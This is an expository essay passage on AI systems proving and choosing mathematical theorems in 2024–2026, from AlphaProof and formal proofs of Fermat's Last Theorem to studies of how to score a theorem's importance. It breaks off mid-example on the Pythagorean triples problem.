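On the hardest problems, AlphaProof worked more like a mathematician who tries special cases. It generated millions of variants of the problem and trained on them before returning to the original. The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, shows why this can help. It asks for which real numbers α the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If α is a whole number, the sum is αn(n+1)/2, which is a multiple of n for every n exactly when α is even. No other real numbers work, so this special case gives the full answer.

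At that Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took days of computation, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

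AlphaProof generated far more statements than any person could, but it generated each one to help solve a problem that people had set, whereas Wang's second program had no such problem to solve.

A year later, general-purpose models no longer needed the translation. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, and mathematicians who had dismissed such models began to experiment with them. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and it took another year for it to become clear what these methods could do in research.

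### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a complete proof in Lean, which took 11 days.

The proof starts from the assumption that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p, and uses a and b to build the equation of a curve named after Gerhard Frey. Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. Earlier theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a very simple kind of modular form, called level 2, must also exist. There are no modular forms of this kind, so the original equation has no solution.

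According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and an occasional remark about priorities, and AI agents wrote the rest. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores each statement with links to the smaller statements it depends on. The agents used this graph to decide what to prove next. Like the Logic Theorist, but on a much larger scale, they started from the goal and replaced it with goals that were easier to reach.

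The agents also judged which routes were worth following:

- On the third day, one agent found a mistake in another's argument about modular functions, and the second agent dropped its planned route.
- On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had rated at months.
- On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument from Mazur's theorem. The agents finished it that evening.

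Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones in this way.

The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved, or about 97%. When Wolfram's prover showed that p·q equals q·p, the share in one round of its search was about 0.04%. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Claude, because the agents had a published proof to follow, an exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and because the count of proved theorems leaves out failed attempts. Even so, the agents could not have reached such a high share by anything like enumeration.

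The whole proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the community effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled and checked it. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, he wrote that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the work, since it follows the early literature faithfully and number theorists were already sure of the proof. The speed did impress him; his own five-year grant promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s.

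In November Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me and without a researcher to steer it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh the length of the original in 28.7 hours. The researchers supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The agents coordinated through an ordinary shared database, so they evidently did not need a special platform, but they also did not have to discover the milestones, which were already in the list of statements.

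### The Jacobian counterexample

There was no proof to follow for the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns maps whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is never zero, every point has a small region around it in which no two points are sent to the same place. The conjecture said that the map must then have a polynomial inverse, which would mean that no two points anywhere are sent to the same place.

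In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, a map from three complex numbers to three complex numbers. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and credit Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

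In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao concluded that such a map was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, every coefficient except the constant one has to vanish, which makes about 1,300 equations. The three polynomials in a general map of degree seven in three variables have 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, so there are far more equations than coefficients to choose.

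The number of candidates supports him. All the coefficients in the counterexample are whole numbers from −12 to 12. About 10⁵⁰³ triples of degree-seven polynomials have coefficients in that range, so trying them in turn would be hopeless.

Knowing the map's symmetry makes the search much smaller. If one multiplies x by a number t, and divides y by t and z by t², then the first output is divided by t², the second is divided by t and the third is multiplied by t. In a map of degree seven with this symmetry, only 26 of the 360 coefficients can be non-zero. That leaves about 2 × 10³⁶ candidates, still too many to try one by one, but one could write down equations for the 26 unknowns and try to solve them. So Tao's remark rules out blind trial but does not settle how much ingenuity the search took.

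Tao also explained why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, so it comes from three pairs: L₁ with L₂L₃, L₂ with L₁L₃, and L₃ with L₁L₂. The multiplication is therefore three-to-one. If L and Q share no root, a small change to the cubic changes L and Q in only one way, so the map is one-to-one near each such pair. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of the space of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

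### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the answers the problem allows. Live Science reported (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent running without a break.

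Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the controversy over authorship that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how to judge the search as well as who gets credit, because it concerns whether the agents found the approach themselves or people had already chosen it. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved that the speed can become infinite even without an outside force.

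### Hundreds of problems at once

The successes up to July were consistent with AI being good mainly at finding counterexamples. A timeline by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists five big results between May and July 2026. Four disproved a conjecture: Paul Erdős's on how often one distance can occur among points in the plane, the Jacobian conjecture, the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the Maxwell conjecture. The fifth, about cycles in networks, was a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) noted in early August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had so far been answers to Erdős's questions.

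Whether these systems are still enumerating in some form depends partly on whether they are looking for a counterexample or a proof. One can find a counterexample by generating candidates and testing them, as contributors to the Equational Theories Project did with small multiplication tables. But checking cases one at a time cannot prove a statement about infinitely many of them.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 it had given the model. By OpenAI's account, 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

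Each result took about three hours of computation on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at one to twenty million tokens of text. The listing procedure, which uses a seven-symbol alphabet, would still be listing strings of nine symbols after twenty million tries.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described how two of the solutions worked. A favourite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The model used that trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". They fit Poincaré's description of invention as the choice of useful combinations well. They also fit what Bessis calls the Overhang, since the trick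 already existed and the model added the connection to these problems.

### How many of the best-known problems have fallen

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the effect on mathematics as a whole. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. This agrees closely with the 21% in OpenAI's release, so the pattern up to July was probably an accident of which results came first.

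The 32 include problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so they do not measure what AI does alone. Laboratories also had more reason to try these problems, because solving a famous problem brings more attention. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, as it was for OpenAI's 4,000, though each of those problems also got much less computation than Navier–Stokes did.

More basically, a ranking by mentions is limited to questions that people were already discussing. If a machine had posed an excellent new question in October, the count would not have changed. *Q* (2026), a review of how much AI has sped up discovery, describes the rate of solving problems from existing lists as a crude metric and adds that the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is hard to quantify.

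### Two ways to read the record

One can read these results as showing that the old claim was right in substance and wrong only in relying on enumeration. Gödel's letter to von Neumann predicted that a fast enough machine would take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, and the results of 2026 come close to that. Nobody has found an algorithm that runs in kn² time, and a system that fails on ten problems out of eleven is not the machine Gödel defined, but mathematicians never had such an algorithm either. By September Scott Aaronson had written, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". On this reading, one should expect machines to learn the rest of a mathematician's job in the same way, by training on what mathematicians do.

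The other reading is that the claim holds only for proving. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August, in a remark that Alberto quotes, that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics "or posing interesting new conjectures". Brown had no motive to understate what the model could do. Later models are much better at solving problems, but the headline results since then have answered questions that people had asked. The Association for Human Mathematics complained about the 372 papers of October, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) replies by imagining Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan about his strange new identities. The complaint is also odd because OpenAI's model worked on problems from mathematicians' own lists, whereas Ramanujan's identities answered questions that nobody had posed.

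The evidence so far favours the second reading, but proving and choosing what to prove are harder to separate than that reading suggests. In the Fermat project, people wrote one statement and the agents wrote the other 29,510. Many of those had to be phrased so that they were true, provable and useful, which takes judgement about what to prove. Mathematicians use much of their own judgement in the same way, looking for the lemma that would make a hard theorem easy.

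A lemma differs from a conjecture mainly in that it is meant to help prove a particular theorem. If the theorem follows from it, the lemma was a good choice, and a program can learn from that signal as AlphaProof learned from its variants. A new conjecture or definition has no such theorem to test it against, so a machine needs another way to judge whether it was worth proposing.

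## Whether a machine can tell which theorems matter

A machine that proposes its own theorems needs some way to judge which are worth having, and a proof checker cannot supply it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, wrote a short script that produced and verified this identity:

Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …)

The identity amounts to 1 + 1 = 2, because the first term and each of the three brackets equal 1 and the right side equals 2. It looks like something from a number theory paper because it contains the Gamma function Γ, the zeta function ζ and the golden ratio φ.

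Li and colleagues also prove a general result about a model in which a set H of valuable statements lies inside the set F of provable ones. A generator receives members of H one at a time, as a reader works through the literature, and can query a checker on whether any given statement is in F. If two candidates for H lie inside the same F, the checker gives the same answers for both, so only the examples can separate them. Therefore, if no generator can eventually produce all the remaining valuable statements and nothing else from the examples alone, none can do so with a checker.

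The checker keeps false statements out, but a generator that looks beyond the literature will still produce worthless ones. Suppose the literature only ever records a fifth of the valuable statements. In the hardest cases that Li and colleagues construct, a generator allowed only finitely many worthless statements finds at most 10% of the valuable ones, because it must keep to the kind of statement it has seen, and half of those are recorded in the literature before it produces them. A generator allowed to produce worthless statements without limit can find up to 90%, even if the worthless ones become as rare as a thousand in its first million statements. These are worst cases over unlimited time, and they treat value as a fixed property of each statement, so they do not predict how a real system would do.

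Evidence of a theorem's value has to come from something other than the proof checker, and for most of the field's history it came from rules that programmers wrote.

### AM, Graffiti and HR

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), written for his 1976 Stanford thesis, started with about 115 concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb. Each concept had entries to fill in, such as examples and generalisations, and a number for its worth. AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and calculated each task's priority from the concept's worth and the strength of the reasons for doing the task. It took the task with the highest priority, ran the applicable rules until a time limit, and added any new tasks they generated to the agenda. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), the rules rated a concept partly by how many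 examples it had and whether it was linked to concepts that already had high ratings.

AM reached whole numbers from lists. It tested random pairs of lists for equality, and almost none were equal. One of its rules was to weaken a condition that almost nothing satisfies, which led to the condition that two lists have the same length. It also replaced every member of a list with the symbol T, which made lists of the same length identical, so (T T T) could serve as the number 3. From there AM reached addition, multiplication and divisors.

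A rule about extreme cases then led AM to numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes, such as 9, whose divisors are 1, 3 and 9. Links of this kind raised the worth AM assigned to primes. AM could not prove anything, but it went on to conjecture from examples that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

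After that, AM rarely produced good concepts. Lenat thought this was because its rules suited sets and lists, and it had no way to develop new ones for numbers. His next program, Eurisko, therefore treated its rules as concepts that other rules could change and rate.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a less charitable explanation in 1984. They found that the thesis's general account of AM did not match its detailed listings. Some steps that Lenat credited to general rules, including the one from lists to numbers, seemed to depend on rules written for the purpose. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded part of the point. AM made new concepts by making small changes to short programs in Lisp, a language whose basic operations are close to those of set theory, so an unusually large share of the changes happened to make mathematical sense. AM is therefore weak evidence that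 general rules can find what matters, because its results depended partly on Lisp and may have depended on what Lenat already knew of elementary mathematics.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, had a narrower task. It proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It tested each inequality on a stored collection of graphs but did not try to prove it. To avoid keeping inequalities that earlier conjectures already implied, it required each new one to give a better bound than all earlier ones for at least one stored graph. For example, Graffiti conjectured that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is never more than the largest number of points with no lines between them. In a pentagon, these numbers are 1.5 and 2. Given this conjecture, the conjecture that the second number is at least 1 adds nothing,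 because the average distance is always at least 1.

Graffiti's test resembles Wolfram's rule for picking out the named laws of logic, but it takes much less computation, because it compares numbers where Wolfram's rule requires a proof that something does not follow. It worked in the sense that graph theorists wrote many papers about the conjectures, and Fan Chung proved the one about average distance in 1988. But people had chosen the properties that Graffiti compared, and Barkeshli and colleagues note that a sceptic can still count its conjectures as human discoveries made with a tool.

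Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, formed new concepts by applying a small set of production rules to old ones. It scored each concept for novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility. Applicability is the share of stored examples that a concept covers. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, "prime" scores 8/20 and "even prime" scores 1/20.

One of HR's concepts was the refactorable number, whose number of divisors is one of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined these numbers in 1990. Every odd refactorable number is a square. Its divisors are all odd, and the number of divisors is one of them, so that number is odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

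The user set the weight of each of HR's scores, so the program applied the user's taste. All three systems have this limitation. Quaresma and colleagues list further hand-written filters, including usefulness, which measures how much a theorem has contributed to proofs of other interesting theorems. This definition is circular because it requires already knowing which theorems are interesting.

### Statements that a prover can only just prove

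Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues published in 2024, needs no such weights. It starts from the axioms of a small domain, such as arithmetic. A language model trained only on Minimo's own output proposes statements, and a tree search tries to prove them. Barkeshli and colleagues explain that the search assigns a probability to the proof it finds, and Minimo treats a statement as hard if that probability is low. Minimo trains the model to propose statements that the prover can only just prove, so the statements get harder as the prover improves. When a search fails to reach its goal, Minimo counts it as a successful proof of the intermediate results it did reach.

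STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025), uses the same principle in Lean with larger models. It trains one model to propose statements that the current prover proves in only a few of many attempts.

Favouring statements that a prover can barely prove is a sensible way to choose exercises, much as AlphaProof practised on variants of a problem, but a poor way to choose theorems, because every prover has dull statements at its limit. If a program adds numbers by counting, for example, some sum will always be barely provable. The measure also depends as much on the prover as on the theorem. A landmark theorem far beyond the prover's reach does not count as interesting, and a theorem that does count stops doing so once the prover improves.

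### A measure that evolves

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, treated the measure of interestingness as something to learn. Their environment, FERMAT, stores a theory as a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems. Each action makes a definition by one of nine rules, makes a conjecture by one of four, or sends a conjecture to the automated prover Z3 to prove or refute.

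The rules for forming new concepts are based on HR's. One of them, Exists, turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Another, Size, can then count the divisors of y, and the primes are the numbers with exactly two. Since any rule can apply to almost any concept, most sequences of actions lead nowhere, so the program needs a way to choose which actions to take.

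In FERMAT, the choice comes from a short Python program that scores each item in the light of the current theory. To test a program, Tsoukalas and colleagues let it guide a run and give the run one point for each concept it reaches on a list of well-known ones. A method called EvoAbstract then improves the programs:

1. A language model reads several high-scoring programs and writes new ones based on them.
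2. FERMAT runs a theory with each new program as the guide and records the points.
3. From time to time, a language model picks out useful subroutines from the best programs and adds them to a library, so that later programs can call them.

Several populations of programs evolve side by side, which keeps them varied. The best programs led to notably more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many members) than hand-coded measures did.

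Gangloff describes this measure as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what people select. That is only partly right, because a run earns points only for concepts on a list that people wrote. The experiment shows that a program can learn to steer towards mathematics that people have already chosen. A better test would leave half the list out of training and count how many of the missing concepts the program still reached.

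Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a target that needs no list of concepts. One could draw polynomial equations at random, ask an agent to find their whole-number solutions or show that this is intrinsically hard, and reward it for each equation it resolves. A definition would count as useful if the agent could resolve more equations with it than without it. This would give new definitions the kind of test that lemmas already have, though a person would still have to choose the family of equations.

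### Scores from the network of proofs

A library such as Mathlib records which results each proof cites, and several proposed measures use only this record. The simplest is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. The idea is that a short statement with a long proof saves the most work for anyone who cites it. Aksenov and colleagues illustrate their count with the lemma "if A and B, then B". Its statement in Lean refers to three basic notions and its proof to four, so the ratio is 4/3.

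They pair this with a second score, the length of the whole item with every definition written out, divided by its length as written. The small lemma scores 1 because it has no definitions to write out, while the score is enormous for the deep items in Mathlib that expand to astronomical lengths.

The ratio depends on how people divide up a proof. The last step of a famous theorem may be a one-line citation of a lemma that contains the whole argument, in which case the ratio is high for the lemma and low for the theorem. Aksenov and colleagues found finished theorems in Mathlib of fewer than ten tokens for this reason. The ratio can also be high for a routine calculation with a short statement and a long proof, and low for an important theorem such as the infinitude of the primes, which Euclid proved in a few lines.

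Consistency statements give a cleaner counterexample. One such statement is the theorem that ZFC has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. If ZFC is consistent, this is provable for each k, because one can check all the shorter strings. Pavel Pudlák showed that its shortest proof has at least about √k symbols, whatever definitions are used to shorten it. With k = 10¹⁰⁰, the statement fits on a line and the proof needs about 10⁵⁰ symbols. Using a Busy Beaver number for k makes the ratio of proof length to statement length larger still. Aksenov and colleagues regard these theorems as logical curiosities, since there is one for every k and few people would care about any of them.

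Their remedy is to reward theorems that other valuable items cite, which is the same idea as Quaresma's usefulness. This is circular, because an item's value depends on the value of the items that cite it. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, handles the circularity by modeling a walker who moves through the library. With probability α, the walker moves to an item that the current one cites. Otherwise, the walker jumps to a random item, chosen with probability proportional to its compression score, which combines the two ratios above. An item's PageRank is the share of time that the walker spends there.

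The calculation below uses an invented library of five items. A lemma and a curiosity both cite an axiom, and two theorems cite the lemma. The axiom cites nothing, so the walker always jumps from there.

| Item | Compression score | Share of time, α = 0.5 | Share of time, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | 0 | 23% | 34% |
| Lemma | 1 | 23% | 25% |
| Theorem 1 | 2 | 15% | 12% |
| Theorem 2 | 2 | 15% | 12% |
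| Curiosity | 3 | 23% | 18% |

Citations raise the lemma's low score to match the curiosity's at α = 0.5 and exceed it at α = 0.8. But α = 0.8 also ranks the axiom first, and readers don't consult a library for its axioms. Aksenov and colleagues expect α to need tuning for this reason. Nothing cites the curiosity, but it outranks both theorems at either setting because the walker keeps jumping back to it, so PageRank weakens the counterexample without removing it.

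A third measure counts the symbols that a library saves by stating and proving a result once. If a lemma has a statement of 10 symbols and a proof of 50, and four other proofs use it, then repeating its proof in each would take 200 symbols. Stating and proving it once takes 60, so the saving is 140. If only one proof used it, the saving would be −10.

These are all plausible ideas about what matters. When Aksenov and colleagues published theirs in March 2026, they wrote that it still needed to be compared systematically with human judgments.

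### A test against what mathematicians single out

Gangloff, at the University of Ostrava, carried out such a comparison in November 2026. The study does not ask mathematicians for their opinions. It looks at which theorems they have already singled out, and the main data are the 237,115 hand-written theorems in a recent version of Mathlib. There are three kinds of evidence:

- Files in Mathlib often begin with a list of their main results, which picks out 3,205 theorems.
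- Four lists kept alongside Mathlib, such as a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate course, link to others.
- Comments in the code call 1,684 theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

For each theorem, Gangloff computed features available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof to statement length, how many layers of earlier results lie beneath the theorem, how many areas of mathematics its proof draws on, and how much it differs from earlier results. Other features measured later use, including PageRank and the saving in symbols. Gangloff then used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated the singled-out theorems from the others, and tested those weights on files not used in the fitting.

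The measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen singled-out theorem above a randomly chosen other one. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 5, and three others score 7, 4 and 1. The singled-out theorem has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compared only theorems from the same area of mathematics, so that a score could not get a higher AUROC by ranking areas with more famous results above others.

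| Score | Main results | Lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Later use, including PageRank | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All features known once a theorem is proved | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model that sees the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Those features and the language model together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

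The ratio carries information, but the combination does much better. Adding later use to the other features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. This counts against the idea that a theorem matters because many proofs cite it, although Gangloff tested ordinary PageRank and not the version that favours compression. The length of a proof with every citation written out, which is close to what Aksenov and colleagues measure, reaches an AUROC of about 0.72 on its own and is almost the same feature as the number of layers.

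Gangloff also tested the barely provable criterion on a sample of 8,539 theorems. An automated prover with 32 attempts solved 8% of the singled-out theorems, 18% of comparable theorems from the same file or area, and 38% of theorems chosen at random. Important theorems tend to be harder, but difficulty alone gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56, and proof size already captured most of the information in difficulty.

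An AUROC of 0.78 is far too low to pick out the theorems that matter. At that level, about 22% of Mathlib's unmarked theorems, or about 50,000, outrank a typical main result. Some of these may deserve to be main results, since the lists are incomplete, but a program that kept every theorem ranked above a typical main result would still keep far too many.

Everything in Mathlib is also there because someone thought it worth writing down. The test therefore shows how well a score ranks theorems that people wanted, not how well it would find them in a machine's output. The study also didn't let a program search for statements with high scores. Such a search might well find theorems like the consistency statements, which have the long proofs and short statements that raise the score.

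The language model did about as well as the features when it also saw the proof, and better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model's knowledge of the results that courses teach and surveys describe. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, released in 2024, and a larger model from the same year gave similar results. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the comparison does not show how well a current model can judge which theorems matter.

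### How much of the taste is shared

The three groups of theorems hardly overlap. Only 3% of the theorems found among the main results or on the curated lists appear in both. Yet the weights that predict one group predict the others nearly as well. When Gangloff fitted a single set of weights to all three groups, it reached an AUROC of 0.758 for main results, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to main results alone. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91% of the improvement over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). They keep 99% for the lists and 98% for the names.

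The shared weights favour a theorem that has a long proof relative to its statement, rests on many layers of earlier results, draws on several areas and differs from what came before. This fits Hardy's idea of depth rather well. Gangloff had expected mathematicians in different areas to value different things, but giving each area its own weights made the predictions slightly worse.

The agreement is about broad preferences, and the low overlap shows that it leaves much undetermined. It could also reflect one community's habits, so Gangloff applied Mathlib's weights to two other libraries. For the theorems on Metamath's list of 100 famous ones, Mathlib's weights scored 0.769, while weights fitted to Metamath itself scored 0.778. In the library of the proof assistant HOL Light, Mathlib's weights did better than HOL Light's own for theorems named after people, but worse for its list of 100.

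For the large group of Metamath theorems whose names do not come from a person, the AUROC was 0.416, which is worse than guessing. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and resemble the named laws that Wolfram's rule picked out. Mathematicians name starting points as well as deep consequences, and a score that rewards long proofs ranks the starting points near the bottom.

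Research papers are a harder test, because nobody has written out their proofs formally. Using 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors stated in the introduction. Predictions from features of the statements alone scored 0.529, hardly better than guessing, and predictions from features of the proofs scored 0.626. The language model scored 0.669. It scored slightly higher on papers posted after its release, so its score did not come simply from having seen in training which results became known.

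Gangloff also found personal taste among the 500 most prolific authors. Weights fitted to one half of an author's papers resembled those fitted to the other half more than four times as closely as two random sets of papers from the same field resembled each other. The personal part was small compared with the taste that authors shared.

### Variants and definitions

The same features do badly at choosing between a theorem and its close variants, the choice that a machine exploring on its own would face most often. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, kept those that an automated prover could prove, and tested whether a score would rank the original theorem first, typically among six candidates.

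The features picked the real theorem in 33% of cases and the language model in 34%, against 21% by chance. The figure for the features excludes one that measured how predictable the statement was, given the text before it in the file. With that feature included, the initial result was 55%, but authors write the preceding text to lead up to the theorem, so the feature in effect revealed the answer.

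Even the remaining gain probably does not reflect taste. Gangloff fitted the weights on all but one type of variant and tested them on the type left out. The weights identified the real theorem little better than a coin toss when the alternatives were weaker versions or generalisations, and only 16% of the time when they were special cases. The weights had evidently captured how the language model constructs each type of variant, not what makes the original preferable.

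The results for definitions were also weak. Mathlib's files list 2,735 main definitions among some 43,000. The features available at the start reached an AUROC of 0.609, the language model 0.549, and weights carried over from theorems 0.522. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, although it had not improved predictions for theorems. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

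If so, a machine would need to predict future use, which Collas doubted a trained ranker could do. In a small test, Gangloff tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024 would be among the most used about two years later. The features did not improve the predictions once the program took into account how much each definition was already used.

This is some evidence for Collas, but not much. Two years is a short time for a definition to catch on, and the features describe its form, such as its length and the number of layers beneath it. A mathematician who backs a new definition relies on ideas about what it will help to prove. A strong prover could test this directly by attempting a range of open questions with and without the definition and comparing the results. Gangloff suggests something similar, that an agent should keep a new definition for a while and judge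 it by its use. The random equations proposed by Barkeshli and colleagues could supply the questions.

### Ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics

Barkeshli and colleagues drew up ten criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics on its own. They do not require it to go beyond what people know, only beyond what it knew at the start. By the evidence available in late 2026, the position is roughly this:

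| Criterion | Position |
|---|---|
| 1. It works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts | Met by any agent that works in Lean |
| 2. It produces proofs that others can verify | Met |
| 3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, in the sense of hard to prove from what it knows | Partly met, since a strong prover can try and fail to find an easy proof |
| 4. It proposes new theorems and proves them | Met by Minimo, and on a large scale by the agents that wrote lemmas for Fermat's Last Theorem |
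| 5. It proposes new definitions | Met by FERMAT in elementary areas |
| 6. It selects a few of its proposals as discoveries | Met in form by Graffiti and FERMAT |
| 7. It gives reasons for the selection, which may be numerical | Met in form, even by AM |
| 8. It produces a research programme, with a sense of what is in reach and the taste to evaluate it | Not met |
| 9. Independent tests confirm its choices | Partly met, by the papers on Graffiti's conjectures |
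| 10. It goes on making discoveries without limit as its results feed back into its knowledge | Not met |

The paper also reports ratings of five systems against the list, which three AI models made in April 2026. None gave any system full marks on the eighth criterion. FERMAT did best overall, and all three rated it as meeting the criteria on new definitions and on selecting discoveries. The ratings are only the models' opinions, and the paper does not print their explanations, but no evidence contradicts them on the eighth criterion. Gangloff wrote seven months later that models still do not choose their own questions and definitions the way mathematicians do.

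The criteria that are met only in form are the weak part of the list. A program can select a few theorems and attach a number to each as its reason, and still choose badly, as the tests on close variants show. The tenth criterion has a similar problem, because no finite run can confirm that an agent would continue forever, and one that does may only be adding trivial theorems to its library. Whether its output counts as discoveries depends on the ninth criterion, and so on a judge outside the loop. That judge could be a benchmark such as the random equations, but Barkeshli and colleagues write that what ultimately matters is whether the discoveries help or interest people. They propose measuring this by how often mathematicians later use the concepts that an AI introduced.

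## What a proof gives when nobody has understood it

Mathematicians can use an idea from a machine's proof only after someone has found it there. But a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands, so a theorem can be certain before anybody knows why it holds. This happened several times before the AI results of 2026, and people have learned very different amounts from those proofs.

### Two hundred terabytes

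The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a cash prize for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, meaning three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

A smaller problem shows the kind of argument. Replace the squares with a + b = c, where a and b may be equal, and try to divide the numbers from 1 to 5:

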